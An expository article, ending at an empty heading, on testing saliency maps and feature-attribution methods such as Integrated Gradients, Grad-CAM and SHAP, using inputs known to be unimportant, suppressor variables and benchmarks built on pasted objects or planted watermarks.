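# Testing saliency maps with inputs known to be unimportant

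## Saliency maps and the question of whether they describe the model

A saliency map is a heatmap laid over a machine-learning model's input, usually an image, to show which parts mattered to the model's output. If a network labels a photograph "dog", the map might be bright over the dog's face and dark over the lawn. The colours represent scores from an attribution method, which takes a model and one input and rates each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) by its importance to the output.

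Researchers first applied two of the saliency methods still in use to deep image classifiers in late 2013, and saliency maps have since become routine in medical imaging research. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, Bhati, Nahata and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies of three-dimensional scans such as MRI and CT. They found Grad-CAM, a method that produces coarse heatmaps, or a close relative in 21 of the studies. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* counted 76 uses of such methods, 36 of them Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM also appears in 31 of the 127 studies of mouth photographs in *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*.

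A radiologist who sees a bright patch over a lesion on a saliency map will tend to conclude that the model used the lesion to reach its diagnosis. This conclusion about the model can be false even when the patch is in a medically sensible place.

### How the main methods compute importance

An image classifier computes a raw score S_c for each class c. A last step, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities by dividing each exp(S_c) by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Attribution methods usually explain the raw score, because the probability of "dog" can rise just from a fall in the score for "wolf", as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman pointed out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). Below, S(x) is the raw score of one class on input x, and xᵢ is a single feature of x.

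The simplest method uses the gradient, ∂S/∂xᵢ, which is the rate at which the score changes as feature i changes slightly. Simonyan and colleagues motivated it with a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight measures the pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the gradient gives that function's weights. Their map shows the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel, taking the largest value across the colour channels.

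Gradient times input multiplies the slope ∂S/∂xᵢ by the feature's value xᵢ. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero.

Both methods can miss an input that matters, because a gradient only measures the effect of very small changes to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). A ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods give x no importance, even though changing x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

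Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline input x′, a reference such as a black image that stands for the absence of features. It adds up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so x receives a score of 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the scores sum to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness.

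Guided Backpropagation changes how the gradient passes back through a network's ReLUs. An ordinary backward pass blocks the gradient at every ReLU whose input was negative in the forward pass. Guided Backpropagation also blocks it at any ReLU where the gradient itself is negative. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) proposed the method in *Striving for Simplicity*. They noted that the result is not a true gradient, but recommended the method because it gave sharper pictures than earlier methods and worked in networks without pooling layers.

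*Grad-CAM* (2016) starts from the last convolutional layer of an image network, a stack of small grids A^k that each record where in the image some learned pattern occurs. It averages the gradient of S over each grid to get a weight αₖ, adds up the weighted grids, keeps the positive part, ReLU(Σ αₖA^k), and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The enlargement cannot restore lost detail. Bhati and colleagues calculate that for a scan 128 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) on a side, each cell of the final grid after four pooling stages covers 4,096 voxels, or about 4 cubic centimetres of tissue at one-millimetre resolution.

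Occlusion measures importance without using gradients. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the classifier's output at each position. The importance of a patch is the output on the intact picture minus the output with the patch covered.

SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A feature's score is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added one at a time. The number of feature subsets doubles with each additional feature, so in practice software approximates the average. Someone also has to decide how to represent the features that have not yet been added, and that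 decision can change the scores.

### One model with two inputs

The model f = 3a + 0b outputs 6 when a = 2 and b = 5. The baseline is zero for both inputs.

| Method | Score for a | Score for b |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 2 × 3 = 6 | 5 × 0 = 0 |
| Occlusion (replace with zero) | 6 − 0 = 6 | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 × 3 = 6 | 5 × 0 = 0 |
| SHAP (absent features set to zero) | 6 | 0 |

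The table omits Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM because the model has no ReLUs or convolutional layers. The gradient's value of 3 for a is consistent with the other methods' value of 6, because the gradient measures the change in output per unit of a, while the other methods measure the difference in output between a = 2 and a = 0. All five methods correctly assign zero to b, which the formula shows cannot affect the output. But b is the larger input, so a procedure that only displayed the size or brightness of each input would mark b as the important one, and nobody would notice the mistake in a less transparent model.

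### Reliance

In the useful sense, a model uses an input if changing that input, with the rest held fixed, changes the output. An experimenter can test this by intervening, but the claim must specify the range of changes. In the flat-topped function above, moving x from 2 to 3 doesn't change the output, while moving it from 2 to 0 reduces the output to zero, so the model relies on x over the second range but not the first.

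The pixels a network relies on are easy to confuse with the pixels a person would look at. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large gradients to coincide with the location of the object, and entered their maps in the localisation part of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, an image-recognition contest. The true object was missing from the method's five guesses, or badly placed, in 46.4% of test images, a respectable result for a network that had never seen a bounding box in training. But finding the object doesn't show that the network relies on it. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which Integrated Gradients also marks the leaf. If the network does use the leaf, scoring the map by how much of it falls inside a box around the butterfly lowers the score for correctly marking the leaf. Bhati and colleagues make the same point about experts' outlines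 of lesions on scans.

Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of images with a grey square to test whether a classifier was identifying the object or relying on its surroundings. This directly tests what the classifier relies on, but only for one kind of change. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top label became "tennis ball", because there was also a ball in the picture. On a photograph of a car, the most active pattern detector in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. Someone guessing which part mattered most to the output from the picture, or even from the network's strongest internal response, could easily have been wrong.

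Features the model relies on can also be confused with features that predict the label. Suppose that in the data behind f = 3a + 0b, b is always 2.5 times a, and a averages zero. Then b predicts the output perfectly, but the model does not rely on it. One version of SHAP still gives b credit, because it treats an absent feature as unknown and fills it in with the value expected from the data, given the features already present. If a = 2 and b = 5, knowing either number reveals the other, so the expected output rises from 0 to 6 as soon as one is known. Each feature gets 6 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second, so each averages 3.

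*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes a long-running disagreement over which version to prefer. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that the data-based version mixes up association and causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland reply that forcing features to chosen values evaluates the model at points that never occur in the data, such as a = 2 with b = 0. This objection has some merit for neural networks, which can behave erratically on inputs unlike their training data. It is a good reason to state the range of changes, but it doesn't seem to justify saying that the model uses b, since b has no effect at any value.

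### Why looking at the maps does not settle the matter

An edge detector is a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in a picture, without training or access to any model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared its output with the maps that common saliency methods produced for Inception v3, a widely used image classifier. They were strikingly similar, especially for Guided Backpropagation and its variants. The edges also fell on features that looked relevant to the predicted class, because objects have outlines. A viewer who already knows that the label is "bird" sees the outline of a bird and takes it for the reason behind the prediction, which Adebayo and colleagues describe as a risk of confirmation bias.

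They also explain how a map of the true gradient can show edges. Their example is a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU at each position, and a sum over the results. For a given filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are on. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area such as sky, so the map is flat there, but it changes at an edge and produces a line. A random filter does this as readily as a trained one. They conjecture that the same mechanism applies to networks with many layers.

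Multiplying the gradient by the input can also make a saliency map reflect the image rather than the model. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel is zero, so gradient times input scores it zero and the digit's shape shows up in the map, whatever the network has learned.

A saliency map that resembles an edge detector's output may still be accurate, because the network may well rely on edges. But a map whose scores change with what the model relies on can look the same as one that only follows the appearance of the input. Telling the two apart takes an experiment, such as comparing the maps before and after replacing the network's learned weights with random ones.

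Published studies often assess their saliency maps only by eye. Of the 32 studies that Bhati and colleagues reviewed, only four measured map quality quantitatively. The record is somewhat better in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a review in which 63 of 78 studies used an explanation method and 22 reported a quantitative test of whether the explanations were faithful to the model. Guidance is becoming stricter than practice. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), for example, recommends that anyone using Grad-CAM on tissue images check it against randomized weights and labels, and measure how the output changes when the highlighted regions are removed.

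### No list of true importances

Instead of judging a saliency map by eye, researchers could compare it with a correct map, but nobody has one for an ordinary network. This is because, although a researcher with the weights can run the network on any input and test how its output responds to a specified change in any pixel, there is no agreed rule for turning all those outputs into one number per feature.

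Completeness narrows the choice of attributions very little. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that it provides one equation with as many unknowns as there are features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features.

Even for a simple function, attributions can change with the method or baseline while the function stays the same. Let f be the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller input all the way along the line from the baseline. The Shapley rule gives each input ½ because neither raises the output without the other. Both attributions sum to 1, as completeness requires, and Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring one of them is somewhat subjective. Changing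 the baseline can alter the attributions just as much. For f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that Integrated Gradients returns (½, ½) from a baseline of (0, 0) and (0, 1) from a baseline of (1, 0).

A strange saliency map is hard to interpret when we don't know which inputs matter to the model. Wang and colleagues recall a well-known classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If a map for a new classifier highlights the snow, the classifier may be relying on snow, or the method may be misreporting a classifier that relies on the animal. Sundararajan and colleagues found that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish faults in the model, faults in the method, and artefacts from altering the image. They turned to axioms, which are properties that one can prove a method has without knowing the true importances.

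One of those axioms, Sensitivity(b), requires an input's score to be zero if the function that the network computes does not depend on that input at all. This requirement is hardly in dispute. The disagreements over min(x₁, x₂) and x₁x₂ concern how to share credit among inputs that each have some effect. Among the methods above, only the data-based version of SHAP would deliberately give an input with no effect a nonzero score. The formula f = 3a + 0b shows that b has no effect, but in a network with millions of weights, someone has to build in an input's lack of effect or establish it by other means.

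## How an input known to be unimportant can test a saliency method

Nobody knows the true importance of every input to an ordinary network, but a tester can sometimes be certain that a particular input is unimportant. If a model does not use the top left corner of an image and a saliency method highlights that corner, the method is wrong about the model on that image. An input that does not affect the output under study is called a null input, and a high score for an input the model does not use is called a false positive attribution.

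The argument holds only if the model really ignores the corner and whoever reads the map takes its scores as a report of what the model relies on. Under those conditions, one failure refutes the claim that the method never credits unused inputs, though it is little evidence of how often this happens. A pass is weaker evidence, because plenty of poor methods would also have left the corner dark. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, similarly argue that benchmarks with known answers can rule out a method by counterexample but can only partly validate one, since artificial cases never cover every real setting.

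### Negative, positive and matched controls

A test on a null input is a negative control, a case where a sound method should report no importance, or no more than chance. This test is too weak to use alone. Yang and Kim (2019) point out in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* that a meaningless map with a zero for every feature would seem to perform well. Testers should therefore add a positive control, an input they know the model uses, to which a sound method should assign importance. For the model f = 3a + 0b, the all-zero map passes the negative control on b but fails the positive control on a. A map that gives every input the same positive score does the reverse.

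Yang and Kim also warn that attribution methods may work on different scales, so a score of 0.1 on a null input may be large for one method and negligible for another. They therefore compare each method's scores across two models. They average the scores in one region of an image for a model that relies on the region, then subtract the average for a second model that relies on it less (they made such pairs by pasting objects into photographs of scenes). A blank map gets a difference of zero, and so does an edge detector, because both models receive the same image.

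A matched control is a region or feature that resembles the one under test in size, shape or activity, but that the method did not pick. Suppose a method highlights a dog's face, and covering the face with a grey square lowers the "dog" score by 4. A square of that size might lower the score by 4 anywhere on the dog, so the tester should also cover an equally large and equally detailed patch that the method did not highlight, and credit the method only with the difference between the two drops.

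### Four senses of "known to be unimportant"

A tester can call an input unimportant on four grounds, from strongest to weakest: it has no path to the model's output, it has no effect in any tested combination with other features, it has no effect in one context, or it doesn't help predict the label. A saliency method fails the test if it highlights the input, but the failure means much less when the grounds are weak.

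If no chain of computation leads from an input to the output, changing that input cannot affect the output, however large the change and whatever the other inputs are. The tester knows this from how the model is built, without having to sample any inputs. Researchers can set this up in a real network, for example by feeding in a second image and cutting its connections to the output.

Without such a guarantee, the tester can try removing the input while different combinations of the other inputs are present. *Do Explanations Explain?* (Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, 2022) borrows a definition from game theory, in which a feature is null if adding it never changes the output, whichever other features are present. With n features, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations of the others to check. That is 512 for ten features and far too many for the individual pixels of a photograph, so testers work with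 a few large patches. With two patches there are only two combinations, since the other patch is either present or absent. The result applies only to those combinations and to one way of representing an absent patch, which was random noise in Khakzar and colleagues' experiments. Erasing half the patch or putting it on a different background might still change the output.

Testers often check only that removing an input from one image leaves the output unchanged. Khakzar and colleagues explain why this is not enough using repeated features, where either copy alone suffices for the output. Suppose f = max(x₁, x₂) and both inputs are 1. Setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1, so each looks unimportant when tested alone, but setting both to zero lowers the output to 0. The Shapley rule gives each input ½, which seems reasonable, but a tester who relied on single removals would count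 both scores as false positives.

The weakest ground for calling an input unimportant is that it has no relation to the label, which is a fact about the data and not directly about the model. A model gains nothing by using such an input alone, but its output can still depend on it, even if the input played no part in training. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained classifiers on 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs, some with a translucent watermark. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat. A classifier trained only on clean photographs had no reason to learn anything about the mark. But its AUROC fell from 0.898 on clean photographs to 0.871 when half the photographs of each animal carried the mark, and to 0.847 when 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats did. The mark must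 have been changing the output, apparently towards "cat".

In this experiment, five attribution methods gave the marked area roughly twice the average importance, however the classifier had been trained. The presence of the mark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's relative importance. Among classifiers that had seen the mark in training, whether it had been a clue to the label made a difference of only 2% to 3%. This counts against the methods, because the classifier that had seen the mark mostly on dogs did depend on it. Its AUROC dropped from 0.923 to 0.790 when the mark became equally common on both animals. A method that tracked the model should arguably have separated the two training conditions more sharply. But the bright watermark was not necessarily a false positive for the other classifiers. Clark and colleagues compared accuracy across test sets,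 and a classifier can keep its accuracy while its output on individual photographs changes considerably.

### Suppressor variables

A model can also need an input that is statistically independent of the label. Let z be a signal that is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let the label be the sign of z. Let d be random noise, independent of z. The model's only inputs are a = z + d and b = d. It computes f = a − b, which recovers z exactly.

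| z | d | a = z + d | b = d | f = a − b | Output with b set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| −1 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −1 | −4 |

On its own, b doesn't help predict the label, since b = 3 occurs as often with a positive label as with a negative one. But setting b to zero gives the output the wrong sign in two of the four rows. If d is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, guessing the label from the sign of a is right about 69% of the time, guessing from b is right 50% of the time, and f is always right.

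Statisticians call b a suppressor variable. In a medical example from Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure changes with age. A good model then uses age to correct the blood pressure reading, even though age alone would not help predict the disease.

In the first row of the table, the gradient is 1 for a and −1 for b. Gradient times input gives 4 and −3, as do occlusion, Integrated Gradients and SHAP if zero stands for an absent input. The nonzero scores for b correctly reflect the model's reliance on it, because changing b with a held fixed changes the output. A tester who concluded that b is null because it cannot predict the label would wrongly fail all of these methods.

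Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, raised the problem for people who study the brain with linear models. A large weight may belong to a measurement that has no statistical relation to what the model predicts. In one of their examples, a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue needs to know where a cognitive function originates, and the weight on a channel that only helps to cancel noise could lead the surgeon to the wrong place. They proposed looking instead at the covariance between each input and the model's output, which they call the activation pattern. For f = a − b the output is z, so the pattern is 1 for a and 0 for b.

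Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) later turned this into a benchmark in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They generated 8 × 8 pixel images with a class signal in two areas on the left. A distractor with no class information overlapped the signal at the top left and also covered an area at the top right. Correlated noise covered the whole image. They trained linear classifiers on these images and tested whether each method's maps picked out the pixels related to the label. When the signal was strong, the activation pattern and methods built on it came close to a perfect score. SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one input) and several other methods put substantial importance on the top right, and LIME's maps were only slightly better than chance at distinguishing pixels related to the label from the rest. Some methods gave the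 distractor at the top right more importance than the pure signal at the bottom left.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) then derived formulas for a similar two-input problem in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. The gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both common versions of SHAP all assign importance to the suppressor whenever the noise in the two inputs is correlated. Ranking the inputs and keeping only the top one does not help, since the suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the informative input. In the example above, if the noise in a were three times as strong, so that a = z + 3d, the model would have to be f = a − 3b, which gives the suppressor b three times the weight of a.

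*XAI-TRIS*, by Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), extends the benchmark to non-linear problems. The task is to tell apart two shapes, each made of four blocks like a Tetris piece, on a noisy background. In one version the researchers smoothed the noise, so that the background next to a shape reveals something about the noise over it. Most of the 16 attribution methods then did worse at confining importance to the shape. On the smoothed backgrounds, a plain edge detector beat nearly all of them when the shapes moved and rotated, or when the label depended on a combination of both shapes.

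These benchmarks count credit given to b as a false positive, but it is not one in the sense used here, since the model uses b. The edge detector can score highest on such a test without any access to the model, so the test measures how well a map locates the shape. A method might score badly on the smoothed backgrounds because it correctly gives credit to background that the network uses to cancel noise, or because it is inaccurate. The benchmark scores cannot distinguish the two.

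Haufe, Wilming and colleagues prefer their criterion because, they argue, people usually consult saliency maps to draw conclusions about the world, such as whether a feature is related to a disease. They consider a method unfit for this unless every feature it marks as important is statistically associated with the target. A map that correctly shows what the model relies on would indeed mislead a clinician who took a high score for age to mean that age is a risk factor. But the activation pattern would mislead an engineer who wanted to know what happens if the hospital stops recording age, because it gives age a zero even though the model's predictions would get worse without it. The right control therefore depends on which of these questions the map is meant to answer.

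Whether a model relies on an input also depends on which changes are considered. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues note that in an example like f = a − b, intervening on the suppressor does not change the output, because the model is built to be invariant to it. They mean a change to the noise itself, which alters a and b together. If b changes while a is held fixed, the output changes, and in that sense the model relies on b.

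### How much a pass or a failure should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare strong and weak controls. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a method tracks the model, meaning that its scores change with what the model relies on, or that it does not. Suppose also that trackers pass a certain control 95% of the time, and non-trackers 60% of the time. These figures are invented for illustration. After a pass, the probability that the method is a tracker is

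0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.475 / 0.775 ≈ 0.61.

After a failure, the probability that the method is a tracker is 0.025 / 0.225 ≈ 0.11. A failure is much more informative than a pass, because trackers rarely fail this control while non-trackers often pass it.

| Control | Trackers pass | Non-trackers pass | Probability of tracking after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
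| Easy to pass | 95% | 60% | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Hard for non-trackers to pass | 95% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Easy to pass, with a 30% chance that the model uses the "null" input | 66.5% | 60% | 0.53 | 0.46 |

A conspicuous null input makes a control harder for non-trackers to pass. A method that merely marks edges will leave a smooth grey patch dark and pass, whether or not the model uses the patch, but it will fail on a null input full of bright, sharp detail. Adding a positive control also helps, because a blank map would fail it. A blank map passes every negative control, so if it were the only alternative to a tracker, passing a negative control would slightly lower the probability of tracking, from 0.50 to about 0.49.

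Repeating an easy control is a poor substitute for using a hard one. If the results were independent, five passes in a row would raise the probability to about 0.91, still less than a single pass on the hard control would. The results probably would not be independent, because a method that marks edges will pass on all five smooth patches if it passes on one, since none of them has edges to mark.

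The last row of the table applies to tests that rest on a doubtful claim of unimportance, such as inferring that a model ignores an input because the input cannot predict the label. The row is based on a 30% chance that the model uses the supposedly null input, in which case a tracker will highlight it and fail. The pass rate of non-trackers stays at 60%, on the assumption that their maps do not depend on whether the model uses the input. A failure then lowers the probability of tracking only from 0.50 to 0.46.

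### Controls and their rivals

Control experiments should arguably be the main evidence on whether a saliency method tracks the model. The tester knows part of the correct answer in advance, and knows it from the model rather than from human ideas about what ought to matter. The test also runs the actual software on an actual network, including any approximations and bugs the software contains. The main objection is that each control covers only one input to one model, often an artificial one. The alternatives avoid that limitation in different ways.

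Proof from axioms is the strongest alternative to these controls because a proof covers every case. If a function does not depend on input i, then ∂f/∂xᵢ is zero everywhere, which makes the integral in Integrated Gradients, and therefore the score for i, zero as well. This holds for every network, image and baseline to which the formula applies. Passing any number of controls could not establish this, and failing one would only reveal an error in the code. Proofs can also supply the equivalent of a positive control. The axiom Sensitivity(a) requires that if an input and its baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature receives a nonzero score, which rules out a blank map. Sarpong and Commey prefer axioms as a basis for comparing methods because a theorem about a method stays true across datasets and architectures.

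The theorem applies to an exact formula, but people run approximations. According to Sarpong and Commey, DeepSHAP, a fast way of estimating Shapley values in deep networks, is exact for linear models and some simple networks but a heuristic for more complex architectures. Khakzar and colleagues argue that a proof can leave out a condition or no longer hold once the method is implemented, so even a mathematically sound method must be tested experimentally to see whether it obeys its axioms.

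A proof about a saliency method can also apply to something other than the model. Shapley values satisfy the null-player axiom, which gives zero credit to any feature that adds nothing to a value function v in any combination of features. But v may depend on a feature that the model ignores. When b was always 2.5 times a, the data-based version of SHAP gave b half the credit for f = 3a + 0b. This didn't break the axiom, because learning b alone raised the expected output, so b was not a null player in v. A negative control on the model would have exposed the mismatch.

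Testing maps against human annotations is realistic, because radiologists can outline lesions on ordinary scans without building a special network or altering the images. If a map is meant to direct a doctor's eye to the lesion, its overlap with the outline measures what the doctor cares about. There is also reason to suspect a method whose maps for many accurate classifiers never touch the object. As a test of tracking, however, overlap penalises a map for correctly marking something outside the outline, like the leaf in the butterfly photograph. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues note that an expert may also reject a correct map because the model has found a pattern nobody knew about.

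A saliency method can also match radiologists' annotations just by highlighting whatever is conspicuous, regardless of what the model has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues observe that brain lesions often stand out from the surrounding tissue in MRI scans. Anyone who reports agreement with experts should therefore report an edge detector's agreement on the same scans as a matched control.

The case for user studies is strongest when the question is whether a saliency map is useful. Controls cannot answer that question, because a map could pass every control and still be too confusing to help anyone. A well-designed study compares people who see the model's prediction and a map, people who see only the prediction, people working without the model, and the model working alone. But user studies are a noisy way to learn whether a map is accurate. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues cite a growing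 number of studies in which explanations made no difference to how well people and AI performed together. They also cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which people accepted the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. People might even do better with an inaccurate map, for instance if it outlined the object clearly and helped them find it.

Yang and Kim present their controls as a low-cost check to run before more expensive studies with people. That order makes sense because if participants do badly with an untested method, the researchers cannot tell whether the maps were wrong or were accurate but did not help.

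## Making an input unimportant through the training data

A dataset designer can make a feature uninformative about the label by including it equally often in every class. Suppose a tenth of the beach photographs in a dataset contain a dog, and so do a tenth of the photographs of every other kind of scene. Knowing that a photograph contains a dog then doesn't change the probability of any scene, so P(scene | dog) = P(scene). Since the dog doesn't help a network name the scene, the designer expects the network not to use it and a sound saliency map to mark it as unimportant.

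The network may respond to the dog anyway. But this control is easy to arrange in realistic pictures and needs no changes to the network, so researchers have built many benchmarks this way. How much we can learn from these benchmarks depends largely on how their designers checked what the trained network used.

### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim built their dataset, called BAM (BIM in the first version of the paper), by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them into pictures of scenes. Each of ten kinds of object appears in each of ten kinds of scene, giving 100,000 images. The object takes up between a third and a half of the picture and is placed at random. Every image has two labels, such as "dog" and "bamboo forest". Yang and Kim trained two ResNet-50 networks, a standard type of image classifier, on the same images, one with the object labels and the other with the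 scene labels.

They then tested both networks with the object or the scene removed. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Test images | Accuracy of scene network | Accuracy of object network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 94.0% | 91.1% |
| Scene without the object | 93.6% | 9.7% |
| Object on plain grey | 9.8% | 93.1% |

In the revised paper, the scene network's accuracy without the objects is 95.5%. In both versions, the network classifies scenes about equally well with and without the objects.

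However, accuracy can hide smaller changes. The revised paper reports that removing the object raised the scene network's confidence in 86.7% of cases. (Its table seems to assign that figure to the object network and 79.5% to the scene network, but either figure supports the same conclusion.) The object was therefore less important than the scenery, but it was not a null input. Some of the effect may come from the scenery revealed behind the object. Replacing the object with a grey patch of the same shape would help to separate the effect of removing the object from the effect of revealing more scenery.

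The first version of the paper reports a more reassuring figure: when the prediction stayed the same, the scene network's outputs with and without the object had a median Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, of only 7.7 × 10⁻⁸. But attribution methods usually explain the raw score, and when a network is confident, raw scores can change a lot while the softmax probabilities barely change. With two classes, if the winner leads by 17 points with the object and 20 points without it, the divergence is only about 8.5 × 10⁻⁸.

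It is safer to assume only that the dog matters more to one network than to the other, which is all that Yang and Kim need for their model contrast score (MCS). Let g(f, x) be the average score that an attribution method gives to the object's pixels in image x when explaining network f. Let G(f) be the average of g over correctly classified images. Then

MCS = G(object network) − G(scene network).

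A higher MCS is better. Over 10,000 images, Grad-CAM had a high MCS and the plain gradient had a low one. But the subtraction does not put different methods on the same scale. A method that concentrates importance in a few bright pixels tends to have a lower average over the dog, and so a lower MCS, than one that covers the dog with a smooth blob.

The input dependence rate (IDR) avoids the problem of scale by comparing each method only with itself. It uses the scene network and pairs of images, one with the object and one without:

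IDR = share of pairs in which g(with object) < g(without object).

The dog should get less importance than the scenery it covers, and a method that ignores the model should achieve this in about 50% of pairs. Grad-CAM and the gradient did best in a test on 100 images. The gradient can do well here despite its low MCS because the IDR counts only whether the dog gets less importance, not how much less. The IDR is unreliable when the dog covers a patch of blank sky that the network never used, because a sound method should then give the patch roughly zero importance with or without the dog, and which score is lower is down to chance.

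Yang and Kim also varied how informative the dog was. They pasted dogs into the bamboo forests alone, then into two of the ten kinds of scene, and so on up to all ten, and trained a network on each dataset. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog at test time cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. They compared each network's drop in accuracy with the importance each method gave to the dog. Among the saliency methods, Grad-CAM followed the drop most closely. Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed from network to network and always showed the dog's edges.

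Guided Backpropagation did poorly on medical-looking images too. In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) trained networks to detect small artificial lesions on random noise or on real MRI slices of the brain. The networks were about 98% accurate on noise and 94% on MRI, but the Guided Backpropagation maps mostly reproduced the background. A network may need the surrounding tissue to judge whether a spot stands out, so highlighting some of the background might be correct, but this would hardly justify a near copy of all of it.

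### Making the network depend on a planted feature

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) object to BAM because, even when only bamboo forests contain dogs, a network can recognise the forests by the bamboo and ignore the dogs. The fall from 97% to 78% suggests that Yang and Kim's network did use the dog, but a designer cannot count on that. Zhou and colleagues therefore made the original content of the images useless by scrambling the labels.

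They started with photographs of two bird species and kept each label with probability r, flipping it otherwise. A classifier that uses only the birds then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), which is 50% when r = 0.5. They then altered the images to match the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every image in the positive class. A network that does much better than this limit must be using the alteration. With 200 test images, the probability of reaching 95% accuracy by guessing is about 10⁻⁴⁴.

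Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks at r = 0.5, altering images with watermarks, blurring, pixel noise, or changes in brightness or hue. For the 70% of networks that were more than 95% accurate, they measured the share of each map's total importance that fell inside the region the alteration could affect. This share should be close to 100%. They counted the region even in unaltered images, because a network can base a prediction on the absence of a watermark.

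None of the five methods tested consistently came close to a perfect score. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its importance in the region when the region covered 40% of the image. A random map would place 40% there, so SHAP got about halfway from chance to a perfect score. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, which could mislead someone trying to understand a negative prediction. Only SHAP, and only on watermarks, reliably gave the region more importance as a network became more accurate during training.

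When r is above 0.5, the bird is informative again and the network can use both the bird and the alteration. Zhou and colleagues used the Shapley rule to work out the smallest share of credit that the alteration should get. Take a perfect classifier with r = 0.8. Accuracy can reach 100% with the alteration alone and at most 80% with the bird alone, and it is 50% with neither. The alteration therefore adds 50 percentage points if it comes first and at least 20 if it comes second. The Shapley rule averages these gains, which gives the alteration at least 35 of the 50 points, or 70% of the credit. In general, the minimum share is 1.5 − r. As r rose, SHAP's scores fell clearly for watermarks but not for the other alterations. This is weaker evidence against SHAP than it may seem, because SHAP divides up the output on one image, while this calculation divides up accuracy over a whole dataset.

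Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights, using 12,000 beer reviews. Attention weights determine how much each word's representation contributes when a network combines them, and people sometimes read them as importance scores. The researchers labeled the reviews positive or negative at random, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. Because the labels were otherwise random, the network must have used the articles to reach its accuracy of over 97%. The articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention.

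In another version, only the articles in the second half of each review matched the label, so those in the first half were uninformative. Over 11 training runs, the uninformative articles made up 4.1% of the words and received an average of 12.6% of the attention, slightly more than the 12.0% for the informative ones. The network might not have been using the uninformative articles themselves, because the representation at each word includes information from the rest of the review. That mixing is a good reason not to read attention weights as the importance of individual words.

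### Simple and complex rules

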